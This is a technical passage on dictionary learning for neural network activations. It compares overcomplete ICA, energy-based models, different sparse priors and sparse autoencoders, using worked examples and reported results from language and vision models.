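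With 64 atoms, the filter methods got worse as fewer atoms were active, although one would expect very sparse data to be easier, as it is for sparse coding. At 6 active atoms, the filter methods were already behind sparse coding, which worked at every level of sparsity tested.

A small example suggests why. Suppose three atoms lie in the plane, 60° apart, and one is active at a time with strength 1. A filter aligned with an atom has outputs of size 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.67. A filter halfway between two atoms has outputs of size 0.87, 0.87 and 0, which average 0.58. An absolute-value penalty is therefore lower for the halfway filter, even though it is as far from the atoms as a filter can be. A coherence penalty would keep three filters 60° apart but would not affect their common rotation, so all three would end up 30° off. Sparse coding with the true atoms needs only one coefficient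 per activation, so rotating the atoms would not make the code sparser.

In higher dimensions, other features cause many small outputs from the aligned filter. When many features are active at once, these outputs partly cancel, which should make the aligned filter look better. This explanation would fit the results, but Livezey and colleagues did not test it, and they note that they did not systematically vary the sparsity penalty.

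These results are discouraging for language models. Twelve active atoms out of 64 is nearly a fifth of the dictionary, whereas superposition is most plausible when the active fraction is far smaller and the dictionary far larger. The test also favoured coherence control, because the true dictionaries were built to have low coherence. And the researchers could choose the best λ by comparing the results with the true atoms, which is impossible for a real network.

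Natural images have no known dictionary, so Livezey and colleagues compared the costs by the filters each produced. They learned 128 filters from whitened 8 × 8 pixel patches, adjusting λ so that the outputs were about equally sparse for each cost. The L2 cost produced near-duplicate filters, and the L4 cost gave the lowest coherence. But individual filters looked much alike across the costs, and their coverage of positions, orientations and stripe widths was also similar.

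This weakens part of the evidence for reconstruction ICA. Le and colleagues cited the wide spread of frequencies and orientations as a sign that their filters had not degenerated, but a dictionary can have that spread and still contain duplicates. The reliable check is to compute the cosines between filters, and this is equally easy for activations, where atoms cannot be inspected as pictures.

### Energy-based models

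The coherence costs above are additions to an objective, not parts of a probability model of the activations. Teh, Welling and colleagues (2003), in *Energy-Based Models for Sparse Overcomplete Representations*, used the filters to define such a model directly:

p(x) = exp(−Σ E_j(w_jᵀx)) / Z

Each function E_j assigns an energy to the output of one filter, and activations with lower total energy are more probable. Dividing by Z, the integral of the numerator over all possible activations, makes the total probability one. If m = d and E_j is the negative log prior of coefficient j, then Z = 1/|det W| and the model is identical to complete ICA. With more filters, the model can still be a proper probability distribution, but there is no simple formula for Z.

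A common choice, which Osindero, Welling and Hinton (2005), in *Topographic Product Models Applied To Natural Scene Statistics*, studied in detail, is

E_j(u) = α_j log(1 + u²/2)

The density is then a product of Student-t curves, one for each filter. An output of 1 has an energy of 0.41α_j and an output of 10 has an energy of 3.9α_j, about ten times as much. Under a Gaussian it would be a hundred times as much. We can think of each filter as a constraint that its output should be near zero. Most activations meet most of the constraints, and a few large violations do not raise the energy very much.

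Training lowers the energy of the recorded activations and raises the energy of activations to which the model wrongly assigns high probability. Finding these exactly would require long sampling runs, so Geoffrey Hinton's contrastive divergence starts the sampler at the recorded activations and runs it for only a few steps. If the samples consistently drift away from the data, training raises the energy where they go. Teh and colleagues tested this on a complete problem, unmixing 16 music recordings, and found that brief sampling worked as well as exact sampling. Score matching also avoids Z. Hyvärinen (2014) explains in *Natural Image Statistics* that Z disappears when we differentiate log p(x) with respect to x.

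Osindero and colleagues trained the Student-t model on image patches reduced to 256 dimensions, with up to 2.4 times as many filters as dimensions. Most filters were again small, oriented and striped, and the larger sets covered positions and orientations more densely. Some filters tended to shrink towards zero, so the researchers had to give all of them the same length. Duplicate filters are also possible. Complete ICA rules them out because Z becomes infinite when two filters coincide, but in an overcomplete model the other filters can keep Z finite. Two identical filters then act as one with twice the α.

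### Filter outputs are not coefficients

Independence has a different role in these models. In a generative model such as x = As + noise, the coefficients are independent until we observe the activation. In an energy-based model, the activation determines every output, but across activations the outputs depend on one another. Teh and colleagues compare the cases as follows:

| Model | Across activations | Given one activation |
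|---|---|---|
| Complete ICA without noise | Independent coefficients | Coefficients fixed |
| Overcomplete generative model | Independent coefficients | Coefficients uncertain and dependent |
| Overcomplete energy-based model | Dependent filter outputs | Filter outputs fixed |

In the running example, the filter outputs are dependent because a3 = 0.6 a1 + 0.8 a2. When the three atoms are used as filters, the third output is always 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. The true coefficients (0, 0, 2) don't satisfy this equation, so no activation can produce them as outputs. Other filters would not solve the problem, because the outputs of any three filters on two-dimensional activations lie in a plane through the origin, and no such plane contains all three coefficient vectors (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2).

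Teh and colleagues describe an inefficient way to sample from the model that also shows where the dependence comes from. The method draws all the outputs independently, then rejects any set of outputs that no activation could have produced, and these rejections make the outputs dependent. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (Osindero, 2004) describes the same distribution as a complete ICA model with m inputs, where m − d extra inputs are held at zero. Fixing the extra inputs makes coefficients dependent that would otherwise be independent.

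Teh and colleagues state that their model cannot separate more sound sources than there are microphones, and they recommend a generative model for such tasks. If the aim is only to model the data or find interpretable structure, they see no prior reason to prefer the generative model. The superposition hypothesis, however, is a generative claim that the network adds up feature directions. If it is right, a filter output mixes the coefficient we want with interference from other features.

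### Cheap reading or competition

Applying linear filters takes little compute. With 1,536 filters on GPT-2 Small, computing all the filter outputs for one activation takes about 1.2 million multiplications. One pass of FISTA takes about twice as many, so a hundred passes take about 200 times as many.

The tradeoff is that the filters lack competition among atoms. In the running example, they return 1.2, 1.6 and 2, whereas the MAP estimate was (0, 0, 1.8). SAEs add a nonlinear encoder, which can at least set weak outputs to zero.

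Teh and colleagues suggested restoring competition by adding connections through which filters suppress one another's outputs. Their preliminary experiments gave good density models, but training was slow because it again required an iterative optimisation for every data point. A compromise that would take less computation is to learn the dictionary with linear filters and solve for the coefficients only when they are needed. Livezey and colleagues' results support this for moderately overcomplete dictionaries with many active atoms, but for larger dictionaries or sparser activations the filters may not find the right atoms.

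## Which sparse prior should be used?

Most of the formulas so far used a Laplace prior, largely because it makes the MAP problem convex. But a prior also encodes assumptions about how often each feature is present and how strong it is when present, and the Laplace prior's assumptions are badly wrong for rare features.

### How far a Laplace prior is from a rare feature

Suppose a coefficient is zero in most activations, and in a fraction f of them it follows a Gaussian with mean zero and variance v. Its overall variance is fv. A Gaussian's average fourth power is three times its squared variance, so the average fourth power here is 3fv², and the excess kurtosis is

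3fv²/(fv)² − 3 = 3/f − 3

Suppose a feature is present in a fraction f of activations, and its coefficient is drawn from a zero-mean Gaussian when it is present and is zero otherwise. The coefficient's excess kurtosis is then 3/f − 3, which is 297 for a feature present in 1 activation in 100. A Laplace coefficient has an excess kurtosis of 3, whatever its scale b, so by this measure the Laplace prior describes a feature that is present half the time.

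The Laplace coefficient is also less sparse than the rare coefficient by other measures. With variance one, it lies within 0.1 of zero only 13 per cent of the time, while the rare coefficient is exactly zero 99 per cent of the time. Among many Laplace coefficients, the largest 1 per cent contribute only 16 per cent of the sum of squares, according to a formula in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* (Gribonval, Cevher and Davies, 2011). If only 1 per cent of the features are present, the largest 1 per cent of coefficients contribute the whole sum.

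### Six priors on one coefficient

To see what other priors do, take a single atom of length one and let u be its dot product with the activation. The MAP estimate minimises

(u − s)²/2σ² − log p(s)

The Laplace prior soft-thresholds u with threshold λ = σ²/b. The one-sided exponential prior, whose density is proportional to exp(−s/b) for positive s and zero for negative s, does the same for positive u and returns zero for negative u.

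Student's t distribution has a density proportional to

(1 + s²/νc²)^(−(ν+1)/2)

where c sets the width and a smaller ν gives heavier tails. With ν = 1 it is the Cauchy distribution, whose penalty is log(1 + s²/c²). This penalty is smooth at zero, so the estimate is never exactly zero unless u is. It shrinks small values by a large factor and leaves large ones almost alone.

The generalised Gaussian has a density proportional to exp(−|s/β|^p), which is Gaussian for p = 2 and Laplace for p = 1. When p is less than 1, the density has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Laplace, and the estimate stays at zero until u passes a threshold, then jumps. With p = 0.5, β = 0.64 and σ² = 0.1, it jumps from 0 to 0.25 as u passes 0.375.

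The last two priors treat presence and strength separately. A mixture of two Gaussians gives the coefficient a large variance τ₁² with probability f, when the feature is present, and a small variance τ₀² otherwise. The spike-and-slab prior sets τ₀ to zero, so an absent feature has a coefficient of exactly zero. *Sparsifying priors for Bayesian uncertainty quantification in model discovery* notes that many Bayesian statisticians regard it as the gold standard. Its density is infinitely high at zero, so looking for the highest point would always return zero. Instead, one first asks whether the feature is more likely to be present than absent, which it is when

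f N(u; 0, τ₁² + σ²) > (1 − f) N(u; 0, σ²)

If it is, the estimated strength is uτ₁²/(τ₁² + σ²).

The table gives the estimates for three values of u, with σ² = 0.1. For the last two priors, f = 0.01 and τ₁ = 2, and the narrow Gaussian has τ₀ = 0.1.

| Prior | u = 0.1 | u = 0.5 | u = 2 | Convex for an overcomplete dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, b = 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.8 | Yes |
| One-sided exponential, b = 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.8 | Yes |
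| Cauchy, c = 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.9 | No |
| Generalised Gaussian, p = 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.96 | No |
| Two Gaussians | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.95 | No |
| Spike-and-slab | 0 | 0 | 1.95 | No |

The exact values depend on the parameters, but the contrast between the first and last rows holds generally. The Laplace prior lets a weak response through and subtracts a fixed amount from a strong one. The spike-and-slab prior keeps nearly all of the strong response and rejects anything below 1.15. A response of 0.5 is more likely to be noise than signal when it is only 1.6 standard deviations of the noise and the feature is present once in a hundred activations.

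However, the Cauchy and spike-and-slab priors make inference non-convex. In the three-atom example, the exact reconstructions are (0.6t, 0.8t, 2 − t). Among these, the Cauchy penalty from the table has two local minima, one close to (0, 0, 2) and a worse one close to (1.2, 1.6, 0). A solver that starts near the worse one will stay there. Under a spike-and-slab prior, an exact solver may have to compare all 2^m combinations of present and absent features.

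### Learning the prior from the data

MAP training cannot choose between these priors, for the reasons given earlier, but methods that account for the whole posterior can. The Laplace prior has only a scale to learn, whereas the Student-t prior also has a shape. *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models* (Berkes, Turner and Sahani, 2007) used Bayesian model selection to choose both how sparse the Student-t prior should be and how many atoms to have. For natural images, this selected an extremely sparse prior but only slightly more atoms than dimensions.

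In *Learning sparse codes with a mixture-of-Gaussians prior*, Olshausen and Millman learned a mixture prior together with the dictionary. They did this because, when they had trained an overcomplete dictionary on images with a Cauchy prior, the coefficients did not follow that prior. A typical coefficient seemed to be either almost zero or clearly active, with a range of possible values when active.

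In their model, each coefficient has a hidden on/off state that selects one of two Gaussians. Once the states are fixed, the model is Gaussian and the integral over the coefficients can be computed exactly, so only the states need sampling. The sampler evaluates a switch of each state in turn, which takes little computation. Making a switch requires updating an m × m matrix, but switches are rare when the coefficients are sparse.

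Olshausen and Millman trained 128 atoms on whitened patches of 8 × 8 pixels. They started with two Gaussians of about equal variance, which is not a sparse prior, and the sparse shape emerged during training. The learned prior fitted some coefficients well, but the tails of others looked more like a Laplace distribution. When they imposed a prior with two separate peaks, the atoms did not become localised, oriented patterns. The prior can therefore affect the dictionary as well as the coefficients.

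Mohamed, Heller and Ghahramani (2011), in *Bayesian and L1 Approaches for Sparse Unsupervised Learning*, compared spike-and-slab priors with L1 penalties in factor models of several ordinary data sets. The L1 models often predicted the data much worse, and the spike-and-slab models still did better when computation was limited. Using the same sampling method with tens of thousands of atoms and millions of activations would take much more computation.

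### Why an L1 penalty works anyway

L1 methods succeed even though the Laplace density describes rare features poorly. Gribonval and colleagues showed that this success doesn't come from the data being Laplace. In fact, L1 methods do particularly badly on Laplace data.

The analysis assumes a random dictionary, no noise, and a very large number of independent coefficients. The best case for sparse methods is an oracle that is given the positions of the largest coefficients and only has to fit their values. If the coefficients are Laplace and d is less than about 15 per cent of m, the minimum-norm solution is closer to the truth than the oracle's solution. For GPT-2 Small, this would apply to any dictionary with more than about 5,100 atoms. With ten times as many atoms as dimensions, the squared error of the minimum-norm solution is 90 per cent of the squared length of s, and the oracle's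 is 93 per cent at best. Both solutions are nearly useless, because a Laplace vector has too many medium-sized coefficients to recover from so few numbers.

If 99 per cent of the coefficients are instead exactly zero, L1 minimisation with the same dictionary will typically recover all of them exactly, whatever the values of the remaining 1 per cent. The method therefore works on data that is practically impossible under its supposed prior, even though it fails on data drawn from that prior.

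Gribonval and colleagues attribute the success of L1 minimisation to the penalty's kink at zero, which produces exact zeros, and to the true coefficients being sparse or nearly so. For coefficients that are only nearly sparse, the tails of the distribution matter more than its shape around zero. If the variance is infinite, as for the Cauchy distribution, the relative error of L1 minimisation vanishes in high dimensions for any fixed ratio of d to m. If the average fourth power is finite, the minimum-norm solution has a lower error than the oracle once d/m is small enough.

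This makes it risky to choose a prior from a histogram. In Gribonval and colleagues' tests on photographs, a generalised Gaussian with p = 0.7 fitted the wavelet coefficients of 8 × 8 patches well. On larger patches it still fitted the small coefficients but not the large ones, which a distribution with infinite variance fitted better. A histogram of a language model's coefficients, most of which are near zero, could mislead in the same way.

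A penalty can also correspond to a prior in more than one way. According to Gribonval and Machart's *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?*, the posterior mean under any prior in Gaussian denoising is also the solution to some penalised regression, but the penalty is generally not the negative logarithm of that prior. A penalty that works well is therefore weak evidence about how the coefficients are distributed.

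An L1 penalty followed by a least-squares refit is a sensible default for finding active features. The corresponding Laplace prior is riskier in calculations that depend on the full distribution, such as posterior uncertainties or code lengths. There, a prior that assigns nonzero probability to exactly zero is worth the extra computation.

### Signed or non-negative coefficients

With a prior that is symmetric around zero, one atom can represent two opposite properties, such as pressure being too high and too low. The one-sided exponential prior prevents this, as does the ReLU in an SAE, so the two properties need separate atoms pointing in opposite directions.

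Whether coefficients can be negative affects what counts as a feature. In some of the toy models, features came in pairs with opposite directions. With signed coefficients, each pair is a single atom, and more data cannot separate the two features because their directions are collinear. With non-negative coefficients, each feature can have its own atom. Requiring non-negative coefficients also restricts the possible explanations of an activation. In the three-atom example, the only exact answers left for (1.2, 1.6) are those with t between 0 and 2, and there are none for (−1.2, −1.6).

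Results on signed SAEs conflict. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes keeping the coefficients with the largest absolute values, and reports better results than two non-negative SAEs on four language models. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the same change cut reconstruction error by 30 to 40 per cent on synthetic data. But it made reconstruction worse on activations from a language model and a vision model, possibly because of differences in training.

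*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) introduces an SAE whose coefficients are zero inside a learned interval around zero, positive above it and negative below it. If a fraction p of all features form opposite pairs, this SAE needs only 1 − p/2 times as many atoms as one with a separate atom for each feature. Even with its extra parameters, it takes less space at d = 2,048 once p exceeds about 0.3 per cent.

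The tests covered three places in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The signed SAE had 16,384 atoms and the non-negative one had 32,768. With 64 active features per activation, the signed SAE's share of variance explained ranged from 0.008 lower to 0.022 higher than the non-negative SAE's. The signed SAE's fraction of dead atoms, which are never active, was 0.35 to 0.82 lower, although some of that difference may come from its smaller dictionary.

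The signed SAE often used both sides of an atom, but in a blinded audit, Wieciech and colleagues seldom found that the two sides had identifiable opposite meanings. The same was true of the other SAEs they tested. Signed coefficients thus seem to save space mostly by letting unrelated features share an axis. Someone who wants to label features will probably still prefer non-negative ones. Signed atoms were better for changing a model's behaviour, because turning a single coefficient up or down had opposite effects, whereas pairs of supposedly opposite non-negative features did not.

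### The priors behind sparse autoencoders

SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity, and each method corresponds to a prior. TopK keeps the K largest encoder outputs for each activation and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does this for a whole batch, so that K is only the average number. JumpReLU keeps every output above a learned threshold, and its training penalises the number of active features instead of their size. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, worked out the priors by treating the training objective as a negative log posterior:

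| SAE | Number of active features | Size of an active coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | No separate assumption | Laplace |
| TopK | Always K | Uniform up to some maximum |
| BatchTopK | Varies, with mean K | Uniform up to some maximum |
| JumpReLU | Varies, with no set mean | Uniform up to some maximum |

Since a ReLU cannot return negative numbers, the first prior is more precisely a one-sided exponential. The others resemble a spike-and-slab prior with a flat slab. They penalize each active feature but not its strength, so they do not shrink strong coefficients. All three priors assign equal probability to all sets with the same number of active features.

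TopK also breaks ICA's independence assumption, though only slightly for any two features. With 16,384 atoms, the correlation between the presence of one feature and the presence of another is about −0.00006. The more serious restriction is that every token must have the same number of active features, whether it is a comma or a word rich in meaning.

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, derive these objectives from a story about how an activation comes about. They adapt topic models, which treat a document as a mixture of themes. A random number of contributions add up to the activation. Each belongs to one topic, points in that topic's direction, and has a strength drawn from a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive numbers. The coefficient of topic j is the sum of its contributions,

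s_j = λ₁ + … + λ_N, where N has a Poisson distribution with mean ρ_j

This is a compound Poisson-gamma prior. With probability exp(−ρ_j) there are no contributions and the coefficient is exactly zero. Otherwise, it has a continuous density. If the strengths are exponentially distributed, the excess kurtosis is 6/ρ_j. For ρ_j = 0.01, the feature is present in about 1 activation in 100 and the excess kurtosis is 600. This prior can therefore describe a rare feature, unlike the one-sided exponential, whose excess kurtosis is always 6.

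Finding the MAP estimate under the compound prior would require searching over all sets of active topics. Girrbach and Akata interpret TopK and BatchTopK as ways to avoid this search, in which the encoder chooses a set of limited size and the prior is constant within that set.

The L1 penalty comes from the opposite extreme, where there are a huge number of tiny contributions. In that limit, an activation is described by its total strength and the proportions of the topics. An exponential prior on the total and a uniform prior on the proportions give the L1 penalty when one maximises over these quantities. If the same prior is rewritten as a density over the coefficients, it gains a factor of one over the total to the power m − 1, and the coefficients are no longer independent. The derivation offers one possible origin for the L1 penalty, but it does not show that activations arise this way.

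### Independence across features

Except for TopK's fixed count and related constraints, all the priors above treat features as independent. But real features often form hierarchies. For instance, every text about dogs is also about animals.

Suppose the dog and animal features have perpendicular atoms and are both present with strength 1. The correct coefficients have an L1 norm of 2. If the dictionary replaces the dog atom with one that points halfway between the two, it can represent the same activation with a single coefficient of 1.41. This reduces both the L1 penalty and the number of active features. However, the animal atom is then inactive whenever the text is about dogs, which makes it a misleading detector of animals.

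Interpretability researchers call this absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates it on synthetic data with 12 perpendicular features, two of them in a hierarchy. A BatchTopK SAE showed clear absorption even without an L1 penalty. Changing the penalty on individual coefficients is therefore not enough to prevent absorption, because any pressure towards fewer active features favours the merger.

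### Independence over time

SAE training adds up the penalties of separate activations, so the prior for a whole text is a product of identical priors, one per token. Lubana and colleagues point out that this assumes features at one token are independent of those at every other token. It also assumes that the number of active features has the same distribution at every token.

Both assumptions are wrong for language models. On samples from the Pile, a large text collection, Lubana and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of the activations (roughly, how many numbers are needed to describe them locally) rose steadily with position in the text. Correlations between tokens also changed with position. Projecting an activation onto the span of the preceding 500 tokens' activations explained up to 80 per cent of its variance, though some of this would be expected anyway because 500 vectors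 span a sizeable part of the space.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, writes the coefficients at each token as the sum of two parts. An attention layer computes the predictable part from earlier tokens, and an SAE computes the novel part from what remains. Only the novel part has to be sparse and independent over time. They trained it on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B.

Reconstruction was about as good as with ordinary SAEs, but the coefficients captured different things. On web text, the normalised error was 0.139, the same as for BatchTopK and slightly below the 0.144 for TopK. Lubana and colleagues also split the activations into slowly and quickly changing components and scored their similarity to the coefficients from 0 to 1. The predictable part scored 0.75 on the slow component, while the SAEs scored between 0.35 and 0.37. In stories, the predictable part's coefficients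 were similar within an event and changed at the boundaries between events. In chats, they separated the user's tokens from the assistant's.

This shows that SAEs represent slowly changing context poorly. It is weaker evidence that the predictable part consists of better features, because an attention layer that averages over earlier tokens tends to give smooth results, and smooth results score better on most of the tests. A more direct test used texts that trace random walks on a graph of nine words. Replacing the predictable part with that of another word changed the model's predictions as intended for four of the nine words. Doing the same with any other set of coefficients did not work for any word.

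The predictable part is also not sparse. Lubana and colleagues found that it had many non-zero coefficients but varied along only about 20 to 30 effective directions. It is more like a low-dimensional summary of the context than a list of features, so the sparse prior does not explain this part of the activation.

### Independence across an image

Vision transformers compute one activation for each small patch of an image, and an SAE treats these patches as independent too. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) shows that shuffling the patches leaves the SAE objective unchanged. The objective therefore doesn't favor one feature that covers a whole lawn over several that cover scattered pieces of it.

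They split the coefficients of patch i into a smooth part g_i and a local part h_i. Both have an L1 penalty, and a further penalty connects neighbouring patches:

(μ/2) [ Σ w_ij (‖g_i − g_j‖² − ‖h_i − h_j‖²) + κ Σ ‖h_i‖² ]

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbours, with weights w_ij. It favours smooth parts that agree and local parts that differ, and the κ term stops the local parts from growing without limit. Setting μ = 0 makes the patches independent again. The resulting Spatial-SAE estimates the smooth part from the neighbours alone, then encodes the remainder.

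Mencattini and colleagues generated synthetic images on a 16 × 16 grid with known features. Across 300 settings and four types of SAE, the spatial version recovered the features better in 96 per cent of comparisons. It always reconstructed the activations better for JumpReLU and worse for TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU. The images mixed smooth regions with local details, which suits the method, although they were not drawn from the model's own prior. Some of the gain comes from splitting the coefficients. The penalty itself improved the detection of active features by up to 6.9 percentage points over an otherwise identical model with μ = 0.

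They then used DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, on photographs with labelled objects and regions. For TopK, the score for how well the best feature detects each labelled class rose from 57.5 to 65.4, where 100 would match a classifier trained on the labels. A language model that was not told the features' source also rated the spatial ones higher. The ordinary SAE explained more of the variance, by 0.11 for coarse patterns and 0.37 for fine ones. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts are not found in the fine patterns, which is plausible for lawns and ceilings but less so for text or small objects.

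### The case for keeping the independence prior

Activations at neighbouring positions depend on each other, but ignoring this does limited harm when learning the dictionary. The identifiability results for ICA concern the distribution of a single activation, and token order plays no part in that distribution if we pick positions at random, as Liu and Han did. Correlation between positions mainly means that a million activations carry less information than a million independent ones would. Independence between features within one activation matters more, because ICA uses it, or at least the weaker condition of Ribot and colleagues, to identify the atoms.

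An independence prior also does not force the estimated coefficients to be independent. If a text stays in French, its activations keep the French direction, and an SAE can keep detecting it. Finding a lasting feature is also better evidence for it when the method did not assume persistence.

The benefits may also depend on the layer. At a layer about 81 per cent of the way through Llama, a language model from Meta, Lubana and colleagues found that the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. They suggest that the assumptions of ordinary SAEs may suit deep layers but not early or middle ones. Their method still assumes independence for the novel part, and they acknowledge that this assumption may also be wrong.

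Context is more useful when we infer the coefficients. In the three-atom example, inference with a sparse prior always represents (1.2, 1.6) with the third feature alone. If the previous tokens clearly contained the first two features and not the third, a prior that favors persistent features could lead to (1.2, 1.6, 0) instead. We could therefore learn the dictionary with an independence prior and use context only to infer the coefficients. Lubana and colleagues and Mencattini and colleagues changed both steps at once, so their results do not show how much each change contributed.

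## How does a sparse autoencoder differ from overcomplete ICA?

Overcomplete ICA and sparse autoencoders both represent an activation x as a weighted sum of dictionary atoms, with coefficients s that are mostly zero. Both learn the dictionary from data and encourage sparsity, which we can read as a prior. They differ in how they compute s from x and in what they optimise during training.

An SAE computes each coefficient as

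ŝ_j = ReLU(w_jᵀx + b_j)

The filter w_j is row j of W_enc, and a negative bias b_j acts as a threshold. This is amortised inference, because the computation used to learn one function is spread over all the activations it processes. Mencattini and colleagues define an SAE as sparse coding restricted to coefficients that its encoder can produce. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost through this restriction, compared with solving for the coefficients.

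Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, which solves for the MAP coefficients, shares one feature with each of the other two methods:

| | SAE | Sparse coding | Overcomplete ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Linear | Linear | Linear |
| Coefficients | One projection and a threshold each | Solved for each activation | Solved for each activation, ideally with their uncertainty |
| Training objective | Reconstruction error plus penalty | Reconstruction error plus penalty | Marginal likelihood, or an approximation to it |

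Comparing an SAE with sparse coding therefore isolates the effect of the encoder.

### What one projection cannot detect

Take the three atoms a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (0, 1) and a3 = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose we want a filter w that responds to a3 but not to a1 or a2. With zero bias, silence on the first two atoms means that wᵀa1 and wᵀa2 are at most zero. But a3 = 0.6 a1 + 0.8 a2, so

wᵀa3 = 0.6 wᵀa1 + 0.8 wᵀa2 ≤ 0

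and the filter is silent on a3 too. No amount of training can change this.

A bias helps only partly. Let the filter respond when wᵀx exceeds a threshold θ, and require it to stay silent on a1 and a2 at every strength up to c. Then wᵀa1 and wᵀa2 can be at most θ/c. For a3 at strength t,

wᵀ(t a3) = t(0.6 wᵀa1 + 0.8 wᵀa2) ≤ 1.4 tθ/c

This exceeds θ only if t is greater than c/1.4, or about 0.71c. If the first two features reach a strength of 10, the encoder misses the third whenever it is weaker than about 7.1.

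The filter that achieves this limit points along (1, 1). A filter along a3 itself does worse, detecting the feature only above 0.8c, so it makes sense for an SAE to learn filters that differ from its atoms.

The lasso does not have this problem. If one feature is active at any strength above λ, the lasso gives that feature's atom a non-zero coefficient and leaves the other two at zero, however strong the other features are elsewhere in the data.

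JumpReLU has the same limit as ReLU because it also compares each projection with a threshold. TopK avoids this limit by comparing the projections with each other. With K = 1 and the atoms as filters, an activation t a3 has projections 0.6t, 0.8t and t, so TopK picks the third feature for any positive t. But K = 2 would add a false second feature, so our activation (1.2, 1.6) would get the coefficients (0, 1.6, 2).

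These atoms overlap far more than most pairs in a large dictionary. If the coherence were 0.1 and only one feature were active at a time, a filter along each atom would detect its feature above 0.1c. Interference becomes a problem again when many features are active together, because twenty others at strength c could add up to 2c to the projection.

### The amortisation gap

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder with one linear layer and a ReLU cannot recover the coefficients exactly, even when a good solver can. The proof assumes that there is no noise and that up to k features can be active together, in any combination, with k at least 2. It also assumes that the number of dimensions d is smaller than the number of features m but at least k log(m/k), and that the dictionary has the restricted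 isometry property, meaning that it roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors.

The proof starts with feature i active alone at strength 1. Filter i must output 1 and every other filter must output zero, so the other filters' projections must be zero or negative. When features i and j are active together, both filters must still output 1. Filter i's response to atom j must therefore be exactly zero, since a negative response would lower its output. Applying this to every pair makes W_enc A the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But W_enc A passes through only d dimensions, so its rank is at most d, which is less than m. The proof leaves out biases, though O'Neill and colleagues say the result extends to them.

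An example with three atoms 120° apart in a plane shows why the proof has to consider pairs of active features. Filters along the atoms recover any single non-negative feature exactly, because the other two projections are negative and are set to zero. When two features are active at strength 1, however, their filters each output only 0.5. A solver restricted to non-negative coefficients would return 1 for both.

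The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that the encoder cannot recover every allowed combination exactly, but the gap could be small or confined to unusual combinations. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier work covered typical cases. It proved that if the coefficients are random and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary, the encoder can identify the active features with high probability. The theorem does not apply to encoders with several layers, such as Gregor and LeCun's network. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues conclude from a mathematical analysis that standard SAEs generally shrink some features and lose others unless the true features are extremely sparse. The encoder's effect therefore depends on how many features are active at once.

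### Tests with known features

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on activations generated from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They compared an SAE with sparse coding and with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), here an SAE with a hidden layer added to its encoder. They also tried keeping the SAE's dictionary and optimising the coefficients separately for each activation. They scored each method by the average correlation between its estimated coefficients and the true ones.

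In the cleanest comparison, the encoders were trained directly on the true coefficients, without dictionary learning. The widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE, and the difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, 20 of them active. When the true dictionary was supplied instead, the MLP outperformed the SAE by nearly 10 per cent, and separate optimisation did best.

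When the methods had to learn everything from 1,024 activations, sparse coding scored over 10 per cent higher than the rest. Sparse coding and the MLP both recovered the dictionary about 10 per cent better than the SAE. A weak encoder can thus damage the dictionary as well as the coefficients, because training adjusts the atoms to fit those coefficients. Sparse coding's advantage shrank when some features were much more common than others, as they are in language.

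The SAE had no overall advantage in computation either. In the larger test, MLPs of every width passed the SAE's final score after about 3 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations. In the small test where nothing was known, sparse coding used about as much computation as an MLP with 256 hidden units. The SAE used less computation per step, but its score levelled off.

More data did not let SAEs close the gap in similar tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues. They used 100 features in 47 dimensions, with 10 active. When they learned the dictionary with FISTA, the correlation score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 activations. One possible reason for the gap is that when two features usually occur together in training, an encoder can use one as evidence for the other. A solver with a fixed dictionary does not use this shortcut, which fails on new combinations of features.

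FISTA's advantage disappeared at larger sizes. With 5,000 features, the atoms it learned had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and its score was similar to the SAEs'. Barin-Pacela and colleagues have also given conflicting explanations of what limits the SAEs. In the abstract of the conference version, they blame the encoder and say that solving for the coefficients helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. In the updated full text, which is the source of the opposite finding reported earlier, they blame the dictionary. The detailed results support the second explanation for large problems, where neither method finds good atoms.

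### Stronger encoders on language models

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three methods, each with 16,896 atoms, on layer 9 activations of GPT-2 Small from 406 million tokens. The methods were an ordinary SAE, one with an MLP encoder, and the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), an iterative solver in which active atoms suppress others that overlap with them. LCA ran for 100 steps per batch. It is the closest of the three to overcomplete ICA with a Laplace prior, although it keeps only the peak of the posterior.

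| | SAE | MLP encoder | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Average active features | 35.7 | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| Dead atoms | 11% | 22% | None |
| Median interpretability score | About 0.6 | 0.83 | About 0.6 |

(LCA's coefficients were never exactly zero, so its count of active features leaves out values below 0.00001.)

For the interpretability score, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote explanations of 500 features from each method, based on the tokens that activated each feature most strongly. A second copy of GPT-4o then used each explanation to predict which new examples would activate the feature. The score is the F1 of these predictions.

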